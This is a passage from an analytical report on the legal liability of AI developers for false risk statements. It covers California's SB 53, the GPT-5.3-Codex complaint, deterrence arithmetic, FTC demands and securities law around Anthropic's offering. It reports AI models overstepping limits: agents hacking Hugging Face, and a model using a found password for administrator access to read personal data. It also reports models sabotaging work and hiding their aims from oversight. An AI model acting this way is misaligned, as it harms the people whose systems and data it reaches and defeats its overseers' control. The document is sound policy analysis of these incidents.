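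A system card can serve as the transparency report. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which could provide evidence in court of what a company knew when it published the redacted version.

The duty to report incidents has a large gap. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the act did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, calls this a mistake. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these, so OpenAI seems to have had no duty under SB 53 to disclose it. But OpenAI might have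 broken the act if it had published a false account of how well it controlled its models.

### Three statements about the same model

Suppose a large developer runs ten tests of whether a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the model succeeds in three of them.

The developer writes, "The model failed all ten tests." This is false and clearly important, so it breaks the law unless the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A software fault that turned successes into failures would probably excuse the statement if the fault was hidden, but probably not if an engineer had already pointed it out. The case is harder if the system card's author is honest but a colleague has seen the three successes, because the act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

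If the developer writes only that "the risk is low", a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove the statement false, because nobody can measure the true risk and the act doesn't define "low". It would be better to argue that the developer had no reasonable basis for the claim. If the developer had three successes on file and no analysis of why they didn't matter, its chief executive's sincere belief would not be a sufficient defence. But a poor argument isn't necessarily an unreasonable one. METR faulted Anthropic's arguments and still agreed with their conclusions, and a company in that position would cite the agreement in its defence.

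Finally, the developer might write, "The model failed seven of our tests." This is true, but the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, and a reader would not guess that the model had passed the other three. The case against the developer would be fairly strong if the developer never mentioned those three. It would be weaker if they appeared deep in the same document, as the rise in continued sabotage did in the Mythos 5 card. The act also requires only summaries of results, which always omit something.

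Legislators softened the ban before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments added the exception for good-faith statements and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed independent audits from the bill.

The ban needed some exception, because without one a developer could be fined for an honest mistake in a field where tests often go wrong. Even with the exception, a company's lawyers may think it safest to say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because the act requires them to publish their frameworks and risk summaries. But it doesn't require 300-page system cards or frank interviews with executives, and each extra sentence about catastrophic risk is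 another the attorney general could challenge.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under it. The group alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The allegation was more about a broken promise than a false description of risk.

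Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

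OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

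The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) partly supports the critics, since it advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". But the card also describes users steering the model while it works, so this ability isn't quite the same as long-range autonomy.

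California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for these fines, would not say in February whether there was an investigation. Nolan reports no finding against OpenAI. Because the office's policy is to neither confirm nor deny an inquiry, outsiders can't tell a complaint it has rejected from one it is still examining.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but the rule's vague wording makes that difficult. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. OpenAI could also have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release. The act allows a developer to change its rules at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called this a low floor,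 since a developer need only adopt a plan of its choosing, be honest about it and not violate it.

### Whether a $1 million fine deters

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and less for minor ones. For a company that cares only about money, a fine discourages a false statement if

chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine > gain from the false statement

Every company that can be fined had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, which averages at least $9.6 million a week. The largest possible fine for one violation is therefore at most about a tenth of a week's revenue. The smallest such company would earn that amount in less than 18 hours, and a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would earn it in about ten minutes.

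Suppose a false statement lets a developer release a model a week early, and this adds only 10% to one week's sales. The smallest company would gain about $960,000, so a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 96%. The $50 billion company would gain $96 million, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

These calculations treat the false statement as one violation. If the company repeated it in 20 documents and a court counted each separately, the maximum penalty would rise to $20 million. A 5% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter the smallest company, but the largest would still expect to gain from the false statement. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, and the count could matter more than the $1 million maximum for each.

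The chance that a false statement will be caught is probably low. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the act protects in some cases) and the attorney general's own suspicions.

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations, due on 16 November, on compulsory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Another state law provides for government-approved auditors, but no California law yet requires a developer to hire one.

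A company caught lying risks more than the $1 million fine. A lawsuit could force it to hand over internal emails and test results, customers might leave, and investors might sue. If its reputation depends on safety, a public finding that it lied would hurt it more than the fine. That is the best argument that SB 53 deters lying at all, and it applies least to developers that have never claimed to be especially careful.

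### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their own frameworks enforceable. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic tests for them, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

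Anthropic said it would use the compliance framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its scaling policy would remain voluntary. The scaling policy would set out what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law's requirements.

Calvin called this framework weaker, complaining specifically that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of models among its own staff. The act requires a framework to describe how the company manages risk from internal use, but it doesn't require the description to include a limit. Amodei again cited flexibility in defence, but in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints he also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

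Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, a lawyer would advise removing them, and the public would lose a useful account of what the company thinks it ought to do. With two documents, the company can set ambitious goals in one and accept legal liability for the other.

But in the same announcement Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly dropped its most expensive commitment, which was to pause. SB 53 had made some of Anthropic's promises binding, but its penalty for breaking a framework apparently didn't cover this one, because it was in the voluntary document.

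The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework. It covers anything a developer publishes about catastrophic risk, including a risk report written under a voluntary policy. Anthropic can therefore drop a voluntary promise without breaking SB 53, but it can't knowingly publish a false account of the resulting risk.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the trade association CCIA. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only on condition that legislators amend it, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the amendment brought it close to California's law. Her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million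 for later ones, and a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

Illinois followed with a similar law in mid-2026 and was the first state to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. In the deterrence calculation, New York changed the size of the fine for repeat offenders, while Illinois raised the chance of being caught. Audits should help more with honest mistakes, which fines do little to prevent. How much they help will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did for factory audits in Gujarat.

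The European Union relies more on a regulator than California does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. In California, the public gets a summary of the risk assessment, and the state gets a confidential summary about internal use.

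The Code also requires independent outside evaluation of a model, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are understandable when evaluators are scarce, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

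The AI Act's maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, so a 6.4% chance of being caught would be enough to offset the $96 million gain that California's fine could not. The Commission can impose such a fine on a developer that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information, whereas California's ban also covers what a company tells the public.

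### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five original co-sponsors from both parties introduced in July 2026. It would require leading developers to publish model cards and risk frameworks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. Its sponsors describe uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, in a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That aim implies overriding some state rules, probably including SB 53's disclosure duties.

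An earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers replace their models every few months, so the override would have lasted through several generations of models.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in late August a committee had yet to debate and amend the FRONTIER Act, and that one member wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. At least 11 other AI bills may be competing for time. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Like the federal whistleblower bill, each of these bills will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 2027.

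Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some respects, but wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

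KPMG notes that the Trump administration could also challenge state AI laws under an executive order. An order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress.

If Congress overrides SB 53, a developer's liability for a false risk statement will depend on what the federal law puts in its place. The federal rules Anthropic proposed in December 2025 would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework. SB 53 also forbids lying about the risk itself. If a federal law banned only lies about compliance, a developer could follow its framework and publish "the risk is low" while believing the risk is high, without breaking any AI-specific law.

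## Consumer-protection and securities law: OpenAI's lawsuits and Anthropic's share offering

A developer that publishes a false risk statement may also break much older laws against deceiving customers and investors. These laws don't mention AI, but breaking them can cost a company far more than SB 53's $1 million fine. However, they cover a false statement only if it could mislead someone about a product or the value of shares, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers or investors.

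### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023.

Most of the allegations concern people who use ChatGPT, which the states say gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. One allegation concerns something closer to a residual-risk statement. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. They also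 blame OpenAI for the agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

The legal theory is deception under each state's consumer-protection law. A state generally has to show that a company made a statement or omission likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something important to them. Many states don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money, so a sincere but unfounded claim of safety can be enough. These laws therefore address careless mistakes better than a ban that requires proof of lying.

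The states will have trouble with the word "adequate", because they have to establish what a reasonable user would understand by it and then show that OpenAI's testing fell short. A state that gets past the early stages of a lawsuit can demand internal emails and test results, which METR can't do. Access to those records could be the most useful part of these cases for anyone checking a developer's statements, though a court may keep much of the material sealed.

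OpenAI answered that its protections for young people were better than those of many other AI products, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said that outside experts review its policies and its models' behaviour, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so all the allegations may concern an older product. That wouldn't affect whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

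OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. This is another reassurance from an interested party, and outsiders can't check it, although the states might be able to if a court lets them see the records.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. The money at stake could be large, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media and children. But that case, like most of this one, was about harm to users. Consumer law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the state has to connect the false statement to a consumer's choice. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT has reason to care whether it gives bad medical advice, but cancelling a subscription wouldn't protect them from an unreleased model that might escape from OpenAI's computers.

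### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On the day the states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but wouldn't say more about the investigation.

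*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. A person familiar with the demands told Curi that each was more than 50 pages long. Investigators could use the marketing and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the inquiry to investors.

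The consultant Brinsa outlines the law in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). The FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. METR found that Anthropic's argument about automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. An advertiser with similarly inadequate support for a claim could break this rule even if the claim turned out to be true.

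However, "the risk is low" may not be an objective claim. Brinsa gives a better candidate, the claim, in a sales presentation to a business, that its AI agents run in contained environments. Another might be Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as its most robust generally available model, which was wrong about attacks through a browser.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practices' benefits. Speculative harm doesn't count, so a general fear of advanced AI wouldn't support a case.

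The FTC's penalties are weaker than its reputation suggests, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company for breaking it. But the order itself can impose substantial requirements. After privacy cases against Google and Facebook, the FTC made both companies submit to regular outside assessments for 20 years. A similar order would make independent checks compulsory for an AI developer without a new law.

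The investigation may also affect outside reviewers. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC expected to demand information from METR too. METR's files could help show what a company knew. But a developer that expects a regulator to obtain its evaluator's notes has a reason to show the evaluator less.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The form must list the main risks to investors. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors, compared with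 38 in SpaceX's filing.

The filing reads very differently from Anthropic's risk reports. The quotations in the middle column come mostly from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The rating for weapons comes from a summary on the investment site Webull.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it wrote in its 2026 risk reports |
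|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | They could take harmful actions "independently and at scale" | The risk is "low" |
| Safeguards | They are "incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended" | They would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment |
| Hidden behaviour | Models have got better at concealing their aims, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Models are unlikely to be able to defeat oversight deliberately |
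| Weapons | The best models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing them | The risk is low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons |
| Automated research | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold (November) | AI has not yet doubled the speed of research (August) |

The two statements in each pair can both be true. A model could cause a catastrophe even if the risk is low, because "could" covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The statements differ mainly because of incentives. In a share offering, an investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out, so the company has reason to list every danger. Investors can learn little from a very long list about which dangers are likely.

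Some of the warnings are informative because they describe things that have already happened. Anthropic told investors that people or models had got round its safeguards before. It also disclosed that four of its models had entered outside systems, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and had read someone's personal information (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). But the risk reports are usually more specific about what the models did. In February, for example, Anthropic reported that two models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" during some tests (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026).

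Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The company wrote that "concerns have been raised" both inside and outside Anthropic, without making clear whether its leaders share them. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz has a point, because an investor would learn more from that estimate than from the warning.

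### Liability for the registration statement

The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote before the filing that existential risk had for years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". The share offering made misstatements about that risk more costly for the company.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who can trace their shares to the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, or omitted an important fact that the company had to disclose or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even if nobody lied or was careless. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement was accurate.

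This gives the banks a financial reason to check Anthropic's claims. Their fees depend on the sale, but unlike Gujarat's auditors, they may have to pay investors if they let a false claim into the prospectus. But bankers and their lawyers know much more about revenue than about misalignment, so they may not have examined the safety claims very hard. No public body vouched for those claims either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

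Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If a misstatement made the shares worth 10% less than investors paid, investors would lose about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

Investors would probably recover much less than $8 billion. Section 11 measures losses from the offering price of $83, even for someone who paid more on the stock exchange. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so a 10% fall from there would leave them at about $87, and investors would recover nothing under Section 11. The price would have to fall 23% from that first close before the $8 billion figure applied. The company can also reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Most securities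 suits that are not dismissed settle for a small part of the claimed loss.

A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let Facebook's investors sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook already knew this had happened. This may be why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research, and later in November it announced that it had met it. No public evidence shows that its executives had already concluded this when the registration statement took effect, but if they had, "may imminently" would have been misleading by the same reasoning.

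### Liability for later statements

Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, whether or not they appear in an official filing. A risk report, a system card or a chief executive's essay can count if investors would rely on it.

In exchange for this breadth, investors must also prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, meaning roughly that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the company must have been aware of it. An honest error creates no liability under Rule 10b-5. Anthropic's July mistake about the date of its earliest break-in seems to have been such an error, but the same mistake in a registration statement could create liability if the date were important enough to investors.

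In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission. They must point to something the company said that the missing fact made misleading. A developer that publishes no figures on sabotage is therefore safer under this rule than one that publishes only the good ones.

### When an opinion breaks the law

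"The risk is low" is an opinion, and an opinion isn't false just because events prove it wrong. The Supreme Court explained when investors can sue over one in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes. Omnicare had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from them. The Court described three ways in which a company can be liable for a statement of opinion:

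- The company doesn't believe it. An AI developer would be liable if its executives published "low" after agreeing among themselves that the risk was "medium".
- The opinion contains a false statement of fact. "We believe the risk is low because our staff investigate every alert" would qualify if they investigate only half.
- The company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, or about what it knew, and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. In the Court's example, a company says that it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

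The first is the hardest to prove because it requires evidence of what people thought, which could come from an internal message or a whistleblower. The second is the easiest to test. Anthropic made a small mistake of this kind in February, when it counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a reassuring one. That mistake is very unlikely to have changed anyone's estimate of the company's value.

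The third fits AI risk statements best, because METR's main complaints concern the basis for Anthropic's conclusions. For example, in the public version of its August report, Anthropic left out its private doubt about whether AI had already doubled the speed of the company's research. An investor who learned this later could argue that the omission was misleading.

The Court set limits on this third route. Investors know that a company weighs conflicting evidence, so the company doesn't have to mention every fact against its opinion. One junior lawyer's disagreement wouldn't normally make Omnicare's opinion misleading. By analogy, a developer wouldn't have to disclose every researcher's worries, but it would have trouble defending an assessment that hid the doubts of the team that wrote it.

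METR had also published its criticisms of the August report before the offering. Investors who bought shares in November could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden those weaknesses. Securities law therefore gives a company some reason to let critical reviewers publish, because investors will find it difficult to sue over a weakness that was already public.

### What investors have to lose

An investor can recover money only after a financial loss. A developer could lie about a serious danger for years, and if nothing went wrong and nobody found out, the shares wouldn't fall and investors would have nothing to claim. After a catastrophe, the company might have no money left to pay them. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. The threat of a suit is most useful between these extremes, for example when a leak or a moderately serious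 incident shows that a statement was false.

A risk can also matter much less to investors than to the public. If a company worth $1 trillion hides a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe it out and cost everyone else $20 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, while everyone else's is $200 billion. The shareholders' loss is 1% of the share price, which is less than many shares move in a day. A court might decide that this was too small to matter to investors, even though the public's expected loss was 20 times as large. Chakravorti makes a similar complaint about the prospectus, which covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm other people.

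Courts also dismiss claims based on vague praise, since no reasonable investor relies on it. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly too vague, and "our best-aligned model yet" may be. Claims based on specific figures can survive. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about safety, including published injury rates that the investors said were false. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. Outsiders can work out a mine's injury rate by counting, as they can the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, but they can't check the overall rating of "low" that way.

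Listed companies also get some protection for predictions that carry specific warnings. This protection doesn't cover a first public offering, but it could cover Anthropic's later statements. "The risk is low" is partly a prediction, so if Anthropic attached warnings like those in its share filing to a future risk report, the reassuring rating would be harder to challenge.

### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

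Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It also warned of political backlash and "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Those warnings give lawyers an obvious reason to advise publishing less.

If a system card contains 200 factual claims, and each has a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 20 claims, the chance drops to about 10%. Honest errors don't violate Rule 10b-5, but a company can't be sure that a court will see them as honest, and defending a suit is expensive even if the company wins.

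Required disclosure limits this effect, as it does under SB 53. Anthropic now has to describe its main risks to investors every year, but it can meet both duties with general language. No US law required Anthropic to publish the rise in continued sabotage by Mythos 5, or the results that contradicted its first explanation of the July break-ins. Outsiders learned most from voluntary details like these, which a cautious lawyer would cut first.

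Anthropic has shown little sign so far of becoming less candid. It let METR publish a damaging review six days before it filed for the offering, and announced in the month of the sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. But it may have made these disclosures because it had good legal reasons to reveal bad news before investors bought the shares. Its next risk report, due by February 2027, will be its first as a listed company, and readers can check whether it contains as many specific results as the August report.

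Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to other people. A law could require such a statement from every large developer and specify which test results it must include. If the law also protected companies that make honest mistakes, as SB 53 does, they would have less reason to avoid precise statements. They would still be liable for leaving out a required result, so saying less would no longer be the safest choice.
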